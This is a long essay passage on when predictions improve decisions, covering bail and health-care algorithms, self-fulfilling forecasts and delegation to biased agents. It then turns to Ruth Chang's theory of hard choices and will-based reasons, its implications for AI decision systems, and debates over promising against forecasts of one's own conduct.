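A predictor can be more accurate and still lead to worse decisions, even if it knows everything the judge knows. Take the same 100 defendants. Each offense still costs 10, but each detention now costs *D*. Predictor A is the one that flags ten people, all correctly. It misses the other ten offenders, so its accuracy is 90%. Predictor B flags 38 people, including 18 of the 20 offenders. It makes 22 errors, so its accuracy is 78%. The table compares detaining the people each predictor flags with treating everyone alike.

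| Policy | Accuracy | Total cost | Cheapest when *D* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain everyone | 20% | 100*D* | below 0.32 |
| Follow B | 78% | 38*D* + 20 | between 0.32 and 2.86 |
| Follow A | 90% | 10*D* + 100 | between 2.86 and 10 |
| Release everyone | 80% | 200 | above 10 |

B is less accurate than releasing everyone, which requires no predictor. Yet if the harm of a detention, *D*, is 2, the total harm is 96 from following B, 120 from following A, and 200 from releasing everyone. Needless detentions and missed offenses reduce accuracy equally, so a court that considers one worse than the other has no reason to choose the more accurate predictor. The court has to set *D* because it is a judgment about how bad a detention is.

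If two predictors flag the same number of people, the total harm from detention is the same under both, so the one that prevents more offenses is better whatever *D* is. The bail researchers relied on this when they compared judges with a score at the same release rate.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one predictor is at least as good as another for every possible valuation if and only if someone who saw only the first one's output could reproduce the second one's performance by adding random noise. Neither A nor B meets this condition. A clerk who saw only A's list of ten offenders would have to flag about 72 of the other 90 people at random to catch eight more. That makes 82 flags to catch 18 offenders, whereas B catches 18 with 38 flags. A clerk who saw only B's list couldn't work out which ten people on it were certain to offend.

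A court with both lists would be better off. Suppose that A's ten are all among B's 38. The lists then divide the defendants into three groups: ten people flagged by both, all of whom would offend; 28 flagged only by B, of whom eight (29%) would; and 62 flagged by neither, of whom two (3%) would. Detaining someone is worthwhile when 10 times his chance of offending is more than *D*, so the court would detain the first two groups (B's list) if *D* is 2, but only the first (A's list) if *D* is 5. A and B therefore act like two cutoffs on a single risk score, which is at least as good as either of them for every *D*.

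Blackwell's condition rarely settles the choice between a judge and a predictor, because each usually has some information that the other lacks. The court then has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can say whether the judge or the predictor decides better.

### Predicting the wrong thing

This assumes that the predictor forecasts the outcome people care about. Often nobody has recorded that outcome, so developers use something similar that is easier to measure. American health systems, for example, use commercial software to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. But the software that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

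The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to care. Using an accurate spending forecast to measure health therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were.

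Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrollment cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Checking how accurately the original software predicted its own target would not have revealed the problem.

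Human review did little to correct it. The health system asked doctors to consider patients with scores above the 55th percentile and gave them further information about those patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. The doctors could in principle have noticed which patients were sicker than their scores suggested, but changing what the algorithm predicted would have helped far more than relying on them.

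### Umbrellas and rain dances

A forecast can also be about the right outcome and still not be enough to decide what to do. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people who care about rain. One sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for which a forecast is enough. The other faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. She needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and she couldn't learn that from even a perfect forecast of tomorrow's weather.

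They express the difference by asking how a payoff π changes with an action *X*₀ when it also depends on an outcome *Y*:

dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ + (∂π/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*₀).

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, which can depend on *Y*. An umbrella, for example, is useful only if it rains, so estimating its benefit requires a prediction. The last factor, ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀, is the action's effect on the outcome. It is zero for umbrellas, which don't change the weather. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so the decision to do one depends entirely on its effect on the weather.

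Hip and knee replacement is close to an umbrella problem. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon after surgery goes through the pain with little benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues used insurance records to predict which Medicare patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all the patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving that group's operations to eligible patients of typical risk prevented 10,512 futile surgeries a year, but it also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year. Even in a problem that needs only prediction, someone must decide whether preventing one futile operation justifies delaying surgery for three to four other patients.

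Detention reliably keeps a defendant from missing court, so the judge mainly needs to forecast what he would do if released. The value of a text-message reminder, however, depends on whether it changes what he does. There may be no message that would help the defendants most likely to miss court, while a reminder could get someone with a 72% risk of missing it to appear. A court that sent reminders to the defendants with the worst scores would be assuming that those at highest risk benefit most. The health systems in Obermeyer's study similarly assumed that extra care would most help the patients with the greatest needs.

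### Forecasts that make themselves true

When people act on a forecast, they can change the outcome it was about. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest. A model built from past records correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumors survive longer, so the hospital stops treating those with fast-growing ones. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors and, in this example, does nothing for slow-growing ones, so the hospital now treats only patients who don't benefit.

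Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 patients with slow tumors and 40 with fast ones were alive after six months. The prediction that patients with slow tumors would live and those with fast tumors would die was right for 120 of the 200, or 60%. Without treatment, only 20 of the patients with fast tumors survive. Because of those 20 additional deaths, the same prediction is right for 140 of the 200 patients, or 70%. The standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk also rises, from 0.60 to 0.71.

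A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model gives patients with fast tumors a 40% chance of survival and only 20% now survive. But it wouldn't show whether the change was good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Any model that improves outcomes must therefore lose some calibration. If doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them effectively, fewer of those patients will get sick, and the model will seem less accurate. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could keep the harmful radiotherapy model and withdraw one that saves lives.

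These results come from a deliberately simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on those details. They recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

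### When the delegate has other aims

A predictor can also serve someone else's interests. Economists study this problem with human delegates, and Bengt Holmström began to formalize it in the 1970s. A principal, such as an employer, can make a decision herself or leave it to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. She should delegate when the agent's better information helps her more than the difference in their aims hurts her.

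Suppose an official decides how many hours of home care disabled people receive each week, and the harm from a wrong decision is the square of the error in hours. Her errors average out to zero, but typically she is off by five hours, for an expected harm of 25. A predictor is typically off by only two hours (4), but the insurer that owns it has set it to award three hours too few (9). Its expected harm is 4 + 9 = 13, so clients are still better off if the official delegates. If the insurer set it to award five hours too few, the harm would be 4 + 25 = 29, and she should decide herself. In general, if *V*ₚ and *V*ₐ are the average squared errors that the principal and the agent make through lack of information, and *b* is the agent's bias, delegation is better when

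*V*ₚ − *V*ₐ > *b*².

An official who knew about the three-hour shortfall could add three hours to each award and reduce the harm to 4. This is harder with a human adviser, who may expect the correction and recommend three hours fewer to cancel it out. Advice can lose much of its value this way, which is one reason economists give for letting a well-informed agent decide when his aims are close enough to the principal's. A fixed formula doesn't change its output to offset the correction, although the company that updates it might change the formula to do so. Keeping the output as advice and correcting it is therefore often more useful with a predictor than with a human adviser, provided that the official can find out what the bias is.

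Whether a better prediction leads to a better decision also depends on the official's own aims. Judges are delegates of the public, but some may follow a score to avoid blame, as Albright's results suggest. A fair comparison includes the human's bias as well as the predictor's.

Even when a person and a machine have the same objective, the machine that performs best alone may not be the best one to delegate to. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person and a machine that have different facts about a case. The person uses her facts to decide whether to act herself or hand the case to the machine, which then acts without further review. In one example, there are 16 equally likely cases in a four-by-four grid. The person sees only the case's row, while the machine is given only its column, and the harm is again a squared error.

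Working alone, the person has an average loss of 204 and the machine 202. If she hands over the three rows in which the machine does better, the loss falls to 54.5. She makes no mistakes in the row she keeps, because the right action there is always the same. But the designer fitted the machine to all 16 cases, and that row distorts what it does in the others. If the designer fits the machine without that row, its loss over all 16 cases rises to about 268, worse than the person's, but the team's loss falls to 5.3 because the machine is much better at the cases it receives.

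Finding the best such machine is computationally hard in general. A designer can instead release a machine, see which cases people delegate to it, refit it to those cases and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues found in simulations that this often works quite well, though it doesn't always find the best design.

Their model assumes that the person knows, for each kind of case she can recognize, whether she or the machine does better. Most of the bail judges seem not to have known this about themselves. The model also assumes that every case has a correct action, so the error in each decision can be measured. That is reasonable for hours of home care, but it may not hold for someone choosing between two careers when neither ranks above the other on any scale.

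## Can committing to an option give you a reason that no predictor could find?

A predictor can help someone choose a career by forecasting her salary, her hours and how long she will stay in the job. Suppose it forecasts all of these perfectly and she still can't say which career would be better for her. Ruth Chang thinks that in many such cases even knowing every relevant fact wouldn't settle the choice, because the facts favor neither career. In Chang's view, the person can then create a reason for one career by committing to it. If Chang is right, some reasons depend on an act that no predictor can perform for us.

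### The small-improvement argument

*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) discusses a choice between a career in law, which offers financial security, and one in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement. Someone might judge, after careful thought, that neither would be better for her. The two careers still don't seem equally good. If they were, raising the lawyer's salary by $2,000 a year would make law better than philosophy. The raise does make the law career better than it was, but $2,000 hardly seems enough to decide what to do with a life, so law still doesn't seem better than philosophy.

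Write *L* for the law career, *L*⁺ for the better-paid version and *P* for philosophy. The argument is then:

1. *L* is neither better nor worse than *P*.
2. *L*⁺ is better than *L*.
3. *L*⁺ is not better than *P*.
4. If *L* and *P* were equally good, anything better than *L* would also be better than *P*, so *L*⁺ would be better than *P*. That contradicts step 3, so *L* and *P* are not equally good.

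It follows that *L* is neither better than *P*, worse than *P*, nor exactly as good. Every step must compare the careers by the same standard, here how good each would be for this person. Otherwise, the result could come from a change of standard between steps. When two options really are equal, a small improvement to one settles the choice, as a $2,000 raise would if two jobs differed only in the color of the office carpet.

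Chang uses cases in which the chooser is the authority to answer the obvious objection that the person comparing the two careers doesn't know enough about them. In one case, someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. The only question is which tastes better to her right now, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

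Nobody has that kind of authority over how a career will turn out. Chang answers that a decision requires only enough certainty for what is at stake. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to keep walking to work, though you would need to be surer that you hadn't left a baby in the car. But by that standard, judgments about careers need more certainty than judgments about desserts, so the step from desserts to careers is a weak point in the argument.

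### Why not call the options incomparable?

Some philosophers accept the argument and conclude that people can't compare the two careers at all. Chang disagrees. She grants that there is no unit for measuring both, so nobody can say that philosophy offers 1.18 times as much of anything as law. But we can rank things without a unit, as when we say that a lifetime's achievement adds more to a life than a slice of pie does.

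Chang's main objection is that if the options were incomparable, reason could not guide these choices. When one option is better, we rationally should choose it, and when two are equally good, we may pick either. If two options are incomparable, we cannot reach a conclusion about how they relate by reasoning, and Chang thinks that whatever we then do is not guided by reason. Yet people deliberate about careers and partners, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to choose a particular one.

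Joseph Raz, who believes that many options are incomparable, answers that even if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the want matters to the choice, it belonged in the comparison from the start, and if it doesn't, bringing it in later changes the question. A defender of Raz could say that a choice is rational whenever there is some reason for it and no stronger reason against it. On that view, rational people can choose between incomparable careers, and this objection fails.

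Chang has a more direct argument in an earlier paper, *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), which also works for careers. A law career could be so dull and badly paid that it is clearly worse than the philosophy career, which makes the two comparable. Tiny improvements could then turn it into the good law career. It would be odd if one small improvement made two comparable careers incomparable, so the good law career should be comparable with philosophy too. This argument is fairly persuasive, but reasoning by small steps is risky because it also seems to prove that adding one grain of sand at a time never produces a heap.

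If the careers are comparable and none of the usual three relations holds, they must be on a par. Chang explains parity by asking two questions about the difference in value between the options:

| Relation | Is there a difference in value? | Does it favor one option? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | Yes | No |

Parity usually arises when options differ greatly in kind but are roughly similar in overall value. Two student essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is solid but repeats the lectures.

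### How commitment creates a reason

Chang calls the reasons that the options themselves supply "given" reasons. In a hard choice, these don't favor either option. But the chooser can commit to a feature of one of them, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. In Chang's view, this makes the excitement a further, "will-based" reason for her, and she may now have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else with identical prospects could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer, without either of them making a mistake.

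In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) develops the idea through committed love. In one example, you are casually involved with Harry, who is heavily sedated in the hospital. His bedpan is full and no nurse is around. Before you commit to him, emptying it is the nurses' job. Once you commit, the full bedpan gives you a special reason to empty it yourself, even though Harry is too sedated to know anything has changed.

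Chang argues that no ordinary state of mind explains this. A commitment isn't a belief that Harry is special, because you can decide to commit but can't simply decide to believe something. It isn't a desire either, since an unhappy wife can stay committed to a husband she has no wish to help. Nor is it an intention, because intentions don't create reasons, and someone who intends to cut off his thumb at noon has no reason to do it. She concludes that committing is willing something to be a reason, much as you can stipulate that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" and so give it that meaning in your own usage.

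Promising relies on an existing norm that people have reason to do what they promise. When you promise to wash Harry's car, you meet the norm's condition. Punching someone in the nose gives you a reason to make amends in the same way. In Chang's view, an internal commitment, by contrast, needs no existing norm because the commitment itself makes something a reason.

People facing a hard choice can drift into an option instead of committing to it, for instance by going to law school because it is the easiest path or because it will please their parents. A drifter still chooses intentionally and doesn't go against her reasons.

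### The argument about machines

Chang draws a conclusion about AI from this account. Set out in steps, her argument is:

1. Some choices are between options that are on a par.
2. Flipping a coin is permissible when the chooser is uncertain, when the options are incomparable or when it is indeterminate which is better. It is not permissible when they are on a par.
3. Only the person whose choice it is can make the commitment that would settle it.
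4. A machine should therefore recognize when options are on a par and hand the choice back to that person.

Bail courts rely on different reasons for keeping a person involved. A judge who overrides a risk score claims to know something the score leaves out. In Chang's proposal, the person adds a reason that didn't exist when the machine made its forecast. Because she isn't correcting the forecast, the poor record of most judges' overrides doesn't count against her.

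### Parity, vagueness or ignorance

The argument works only if parity is real. In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), the philosopher John Broome proposed instead that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. If the lawyer's salary rises from nothing to $10 million a year, philosophy is clearly better at the bottom and law is clearly better at the top. For salaries in the middle, Chang would say that the careers are on a par, while on Broome's account it is neither true nor false that law is better. On his account, a $2,000 raise in that range makes no clear difference, just as a borderline bald man is still borderline bald with one more hair.

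Broome's argument concerns the edges of the zone of parity. If an edge is sharp, then at some salary one extra dollar changes law from being on a par with philosophy to being better, which is hard to believe. If the edge is blurred, then at some salaries it is unclear whether law is better but clear that philosophy isn't. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make law better, so the edge isn't blurred after all. A defender of parity can deny this, because if philosophy isn't better, law could be better or the two could be on a par.

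Chang replies that if it were indeterminate which option is better, we could settle the matter arbitrarily and the choice would no longer be hard. This reply isn't convincing. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient with a certain brain injury counts as dead, and doctors must decide whether to remove his organs. Knowing that "dead" is vague would not make their decision easy, and few people would let them decide arbitrarily.

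Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl go further in *The Case for Comparability* (2023), arguing that of any two things to which a comparison applies, one must be at least as good as the other. If law and philosophy were on a par, law would not be as good as philosophy and philosophy would not be as good as law, which sounds like a contradiction. On their view, at least one of the judgments in the small-improvement argument must be false, however reasonable it seems, though the person may be unable to tell which.

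Vagueness and ignorance have different consequences for delegation. If "better" is vague, there is no fact about which career is better, so even a perfect predictor could not discover one. Someone would still have to settle the question, and Chang's practical advice might hold even if there is no parity. If there is a complete ranking that people can't see, a predictor might follow it more closely than they do. Handing the choice back to them would then be like letting a weak judge overrule a good score. But nobody could check whether the predictor did follow it more closely, because a hidden ranking provides no outcomes to score the predictor against.

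### Can an act of will create a reason?

Even if parity exists, we may not have the power to create reasons. The traditional worry is that such a power would justify anything. If willing makes reasons, a Mafioso could will himself a reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps. Chang answers that a commitment can make one option best only when the given reasons don't already favor another. The Mafioso's given reasons favor not shooting, and he can't reverse that by an act of will, though Chang accepts that he can give himself somewhat more reason to shoot than he had before.

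This answers the worry about crime, but it makes commitment weaker than it first appears. Suppose someone commits to Harry and then meets Dick, who would be clearly better for her by the given reasons. Her commitment alone can't outweigh a clear difference, so it can't give her most reason to stay with Harry. In such cases, people usually stay together because of given reasons that have built up since the commitment, such as Harry's expectations and their life together. If Dick had only a small advantage, her commitment could still give her most reason to stay, because parity survives small improvements.

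Those accumulated reasons also suggest an explanation that needs no special power. Samuel Scheffler holds that personal relationships give people reasons because the relationships are valuable, and that part of this value lies in how the people involved value them. Michael Bratman points out that intentions have later effects that change what a person has reason to do. On such accounts, committing to Harry leads you to care about him, plan around him and let him rely on you, and these changes give you the reasons. Chang agrees that all this happens but thinks it leaves out the reason you have from the moment you commit, before any of these effects.

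So the two sides disagree about that first moment. Suppose you privately commit to Harry at nine o'clock and learn a minute later that he needs a kidney. He expects nothing from you, and your feelings are the same as they were at 8:59. Chang would say that you may now have a reason to give him yours that you didn't have before. A skeptic would say that you have only begun to think of yourself as someone who would give it. It is hard to see what could settle this, since both sides predict that his need will seem different to you. Chang's argument also assumes that commitments explain the special reasons, and a skeptic can reject both that assumption and the theory she builds on it.

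Another question is how a reason can bind you if you can cancel it whenever you like. Chang, in *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, answers that ordinary reasons are fragile too. Long-term depression could destroy both a person's passion for philosophy and her commitment to it overnight. And if a pill could instantly remove a desire, she argues, the reasons based on it would still bind until someone took the pill. That seems right, but a reason to keep studying on a bad evening is of little use if you can remove it just by deciding to stop caring, and the theory includes no account of what would be wrong with doing so every bad evening.

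### Coins and drifting

The claim about coins looks like the weakest step. Chang compares choosing under uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, where flipping a coin is fine. But uncertain options are rarely so evenly matched. If one treatment has a 60% chance of curing a patient and an otherwise similar one has a 40% chance, the doctor can't be sure either will work but still shouldn't flip a coin. A machine that is merely uncertain should usually pick the option with the better prospects or look for more information.

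Chang's ban on flipping a coin between options on a par is also hard to reconcile with what she writes about drifting. In *Hard Choices* she calls it irrational to choose between careers on a par by flipping a coin, but rational to drift into one of them. Drifting is rational because the given reasons favor neither option, so the drifter doesn't act against them. But someone who flips a coin doesn't act against them either. She can know that the careers are on a par, not equally good, and flip a coin because she has to enroll somewhere by Friday. So she need not be making the mistake Chang might attribute to her, of treating the careers as equally good.

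People can also commit to an option after they have taken it. By Chang's own account, people commit to partners they have been seeing for years, and sometimes discover that they have committed without ever deciding to. So a student could choose law school by flipping a coin or following an app's recommendation, then commit to the work in her second year. She would then have the same kind of will-based reason as someone who committed before applying.

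If drifting is rational, following a machine's recommendation in a hard choice is rational too, because it is a way of drifting. The machine would not have picked a worse option, but the person loses a chance to commit. Whether the machine should hand the choice back depends on how much that chance is worth. In her February 2026 interview with Cherwell, Chang said that drifting "would be a shame". She compared AI that decides for people to well-meaning parents who choose a child's profession, spouse and city. Each choice may be good, but a child who always follows them becomes the person her parents had in mind. This concern is serious, though more modest than the claim that the machine made an error.

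### Can a machine recognize a hard choice?

Chang cites the philosopher and AI specialist Bryce Goodman for the claim that hard choices place a "hard limit" on building AI that makes decisions. A system that ranks options by a single number illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it scores the law career 8 for pay and 3 for interest, and philosophy 3 for pay and 9 for interest. If a point of interest counts for five-sixths of a point of pay, both careers total 10.5. Raise the lawyer's pay score to 9 and law wins by 11.5 to 10.5. Changing the weight doesn't avoid this, because the two totals are always either equal or unequal, and if they are equal, the smallest improvement to one option breaks the tie.

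The blogger Stephen Downes objects that deep learning systems already weigh multiple complex possibilities, as people do. But a system can weigh a thousand considerations and still add them up into one score, so this doesn't answer the point about a single number. A system doesn't have to use one score, though. It could try every weight for interest between 0.6 and 1.2 and recommend a career only if that career scores highest at every weight. Law scores 9.8 and philosophy 8.4 at a weight of 0.6, while philosophy scores 13.8 and law 11.6 at 1.2, so the system recommends neither. With the raise, the higher-scoring career still depends on the weight. The system can still settle easy cases, since a dull job that scores 4 for pay and 1 for interest scores lower than philosophy at every weight. Goodman's limit therefore applies to a common design and not to every possible machine.

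When different weights produce different rankings, the options aren't necessarily on a par. The rankings might also differ because "better" is vague, or because the designers didn't know how much their users care about interesting work. In the last case the machine should find out more instead of asking anyone to commit, but it can't determine from the scores which case it is in. The designers also had to choose the range from 0.6 to 1.2 themselves. The machine will settle hard choices without alerting anyone if that range is too narrow, and will keep stopping over easy ones if it is too wide.

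Some philosophers of AI also doubt that a human in the loop is practical for agents that act quickly or often. Chang thinks even choosing a haircut or a toaster can be a hard choice. If a shopping agent made 400 choices a day and one in twenty was between options on a par, it would interrupt its owner 20 times a day. A system that dispatches ambulances can't wait for a committee to decide. The alternative is to let the agent settle hard choices by revising its own objectives, but that would give it some power to decide what to value, which James Moor thought computers should never have.

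Chang is now trying to build the kind of system she recommends. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that she leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes, which uses simplified "toy" models and is funded by a British government program on AI safety. In the part on recruitment, the system would flag a choice between two candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee would say what it values most in that case. The committee's answer would also shape how the algorithm treats later candidates. Another part is an app that would use a language model to identify a user's hard choices, go through the values at stake and invite the user to commit. Goodman leads a separate, early-stage project on algorithms that would show senior military commanders the hard choices they face.

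### Who can commit for whom

Chang told Cherwell that machines can't exercise this power for us, however sophisticated they become. The strongest version of that claim applies to other people as well as machines. Parents have wills, but they can't commit to Harry on their daughter's behalf. Chang argues that if I could will that Harry's need is not a reason for you while you will that it is, you would both have the reason and not have it. This shows that two people can't both have final authority over your reasons. It doesn't quite show that you couldn't give that authority to someone else, as people do when they authorize an agent to sign contracts. But commitment here means putting yourself behind something, and an agent doesn't put you behind anything by signing for you.

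Institutions are a harder case because someone has to act for them. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang allows that when two job candidates are on a par, an employer's representative can commit the organization to diversity, for example, and so make one candidate the best for that employer. She extends this to courts. When the legal reasons for plaintiff and defendant are on a par, a judge can commit to some consideration on the plaintiff's side, which makes a ruling for the plaintiff correct in law.

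That result is uncomfortable for the losing party, because another judge with the same case could have committed the other way, and the defendant would then have been legally in the right. An outside observer could not distinguish such differences between judges from the noise that makes human forecasts worse. A court could avoid them by committing once to a public rule and applying it to everyone. New York's officials did something similar when they chose cutoffs for the bail score. For institutions, then, Chang's argument may support having people settle the hard tradeoffs in advance more than having a person decide each case. A machine could apply the rule they settle on.

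### When the predictor knows what you would commit to

The hardest case for Chang is one where a predictor can forecast the commitment itself. Suppose Maya is a student choosing between law and philosophy, and a well-calibrated app has data on thousands of people like her. It gives a 95% chance that she would commit to philosophy if asked to choose. The app could enroll her in a philosophy program and spare her months of worry.

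According to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang accepts that machines can predict how people would commit, but argues that the machine's values and the person's will diverge unless the person actually commits. A linguist might predict with 95% confidence that you are about to stipulate that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", but the word has no meaning until you do. Similarly, the app can forecast which reason Maya would create, but she doesn't have that reason yet, and the two careers are still on a par for her.

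The gap can grow with later decisions. Suppose Maya never committed to intellectual excitement, and at 35 she must choose between a research post and a better-paid job in administration, which are on a par by the given reasons. An app that treats its old forecast as an actual commitment will count the excitement as an extra reason and recommend research. It will be wrong about her reasons, even though it correctly forecast what she would have done if asked. An app that asked her every few years would avoid this mistake.

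But this doesn't show that enrolling her did any harm at the time. Philosophy was as acceptable a choice as law, and she may well commit to it once enrolled. If she does, she will have the same career, and the same will-based reason for it, as if she had chosen it. The remaining difference is that she didn't make the choice herself. Anyone who thinks the app wronged her needs an argument that choosing for oneself has value, and Chang's theory of reasons doesn't provide one on its own.

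If the app's forecast rests on the fact that Maya reads philosophy every weekend and has never finished a law book, that fact is probably an ordinary given reason that she overlooked. In that case the careers were never on a par, and telling her would be more useful than enrolling her or staying silent. Maya's commitment could also be accurately forecast and still be up to her, because Chang doesn't claim that people are free in the sense of starting causal chains from nothing.

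A predictor can therefore forecast a will-based reason before the person creates it, but can find it only afterward, most simply by asking the person.

### Which choices the argument covers

Chang's argument concerns choices between options on a par, whether or not the choice is important. Deciding whether to give antibiotics to a child with bacterial meningitis is important, but it isn't hard in her sense because one option is plainly better. Choosing a toaster may be hard in her sense even though it hardly matters. Whether a scan shows a tumor is a question of fact rather than a choice between values, so a radiologist's commitment couldn't make one answer correct. At a bail hearing, what the defendant will do if released is also a question of fact, which has to be forecast, though weighing his liberty against the risk might sometimes leave release and detention on a par.

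Chang believes that hard choices are common, but nobody has counted them, and good forecasts will sometimes show that a choice wasn't hard. If her career app showed that only 5% of people like the user finish law school, while most of those who study philosophy do well, the two careers would probably no longer be on a par. A person who commits to law without looking at the forecast may be committing to an option that the given reasons count against, and by Chang's rule her commitment can't make it the better choice.

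## What can a promise or a binding plan do that a forecast cannot?

The internal commitments Ruth Chang describes can stay private, but a wedding vow is a promise to someone else. It also includes a claim about the future, which a forecast can contradict. Suppose you will vow tomorrow that your marriage will last until one of you dies, and a well-calibrated predictor puts the chance of that at 40%. If you believe the predictor, you seem insincere, because "I will, I promise" includes the statement "I will". If you don't believe it, you seem irrational, because you have no evidence that the predictor lacks.

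The 40% already accounts for any effect a sincere vow has on keeping people together, because nearly everyone in the predictor's records made the same vow and most of them presumably meant it. Your own sincerity therefore doesn't exempt you from the forecast.

The figure covers two people's conduct, though. If the marriage lasts only when both of you stay, you are both equally likely to stay, and neither's choice affects the other's, then your own chance of staying is the square root of 0.4, or about 63%. That is better than even, but it doesn't support a flat "I will stay", just as a 63% chance that a train will be on time doesn't support telling someone that it will be.

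### Settling it by reasons for acting

The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues in *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012) and *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that such a vow need not be insincere or irrational. He says you can settle what you will do either by predicting it from evidence, as your wedding photographer might, or by weighing the reasons for doing it and deciding. When the matter is up to you, he thinks you should decide. If your reasons make the vow worth making, they also make it rational to believe that you will keep it. The photographer has the same evidence but can't decide for you, so he should go on doubting.

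Marušić counts something as up to you if the only way you could fail to do it is by ceasing to try. Getting into Yale Law School isn't up to you, because you could do your best and lose to stronger applicants. Staying faithful is up to you, and he thinks giving up smoking is too, even though people who quit for good have often tried eight to ten times. Your spouse could leave however hard you try, but Marušić assumes that everyone at a wedding understands this and sets it aside, so your vow concerns the 63% and not the 40%.

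Marušić gives an example in Marshall's interview with him, *evidence agency and bad faith*. A runner has an 80% chance of winning a marathon place in a lottery and, if she wins one, an 80% chance of actually running. She can sensibly decide to run on the condition that she gets a place, but not on the condition that she actually runs. Marušić concludes that she should treat the risk of dropping out as a sign of how difficult the project is and how hard she must train, not as the basis for a prediction.

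Many people at the altar would say they know they will stay married. Elizabeth Anscombe argued that we know what we will do because we have decided to do it. If you decide to have an espresso, you know you will have one without consulting your past habits. Marušić doesn't think this helps with difficult promises. If you add up a column of numbers correctly but then learn that you often make mistakes, you no longer know that your total is right. Similarly, once you learn the divorce statistics, you no longer know that you will stay married.

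Marušić's own solution has trouble with people who need to plan for their weaknesses. Suppose a gambler is deciding whether to have the local casinos ban him. He would lose evenings with his friends, so the ban may be worth having only if he would probably gamble without it. He therefore needs to know how likely he is to fail, which is the prediction Marušić wants him not to make. Knowing that abstinence takes great effort isn't enough, because he may be ready to make the effort. Marušić accepts that people sometimes have to look at themselves as an observer would to plan. But if they may do so when choosing a strategy, it is unclear why they should stop when asking whether they will succeed.

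Another, simpler worry is that caring more about a marriage doesn't make it correspondingly more likely to last. Marušić replies that your belief still aims at the truth because you are in a position to make it true, but everyone in the predictor's records who later left their marriage was in that position too.

### Letting the evidence decide

Evidentialists hold that beliefs about your own conduct must follow the evidence, like any other beliefs. D'Cruz and Kalef apply this to promises in *Promising to Try* (2015). They argue that if you have evidence of a significant chance that you won't do something, you should usually promise only to try. Suppose a friend has an unreliable car. If he promises to try to meet your train, he has warned you to have another way home. If he promises outright to meet it and the car won't start, you can fairly blame him for making the promise.

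D'Cruz and Kalef's main concern is that promises invite people to rely on them. Your partner may give up a job or move abroad because of your vow, and having strong reasons for making it doesn't reduce her risk. They usually apply a less strict standard to private decisions, where not thinking about the odds can even help.

They allow an outright vow from someone who has evidence that she differs from the people in the statistics, such as an unusually good plan for staying faithful, because her vow then doesn't go against her evidence. This exception is useful when the evidence is a national divorce rate, but it would be much harder to claim if a predictor had already taken her plan into account.

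Evidentialism also seems to forbid too much. *The Promising Puzzle* counts promises to stay faithful, to be on time and to quit smoking among our most important ones, and people often break all three. Few people would want to hear "I promise to try to be faithful to you" at their wedding. Marušić explains that a promise to try is either no safer than a promise to succeed, if the only way to fail is to stop trying, or too weak, if it allows you to stop trying at some point. In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), he adds that promising to try makes a possible choice look like something outside your control.

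D'Cruz and Kalef answer with the example of a child at confession who promises to try never to lie again. She is fully committed to honesty, but she knows that hardly anyone manages never to lie. The example shows that a promise to try can be wholehearted. It is less helpful for marriage, because the child can lie one day and go back to trying the next, whereas someone who leaves a spouse has usually stopped trying. D'Cruz and Kalef also accept an exception. If a child won't jump from a burning building unless you promise to catch her, they think you may promise outright, even if the evidence suggests you won't catch her.

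### Resolving without believing

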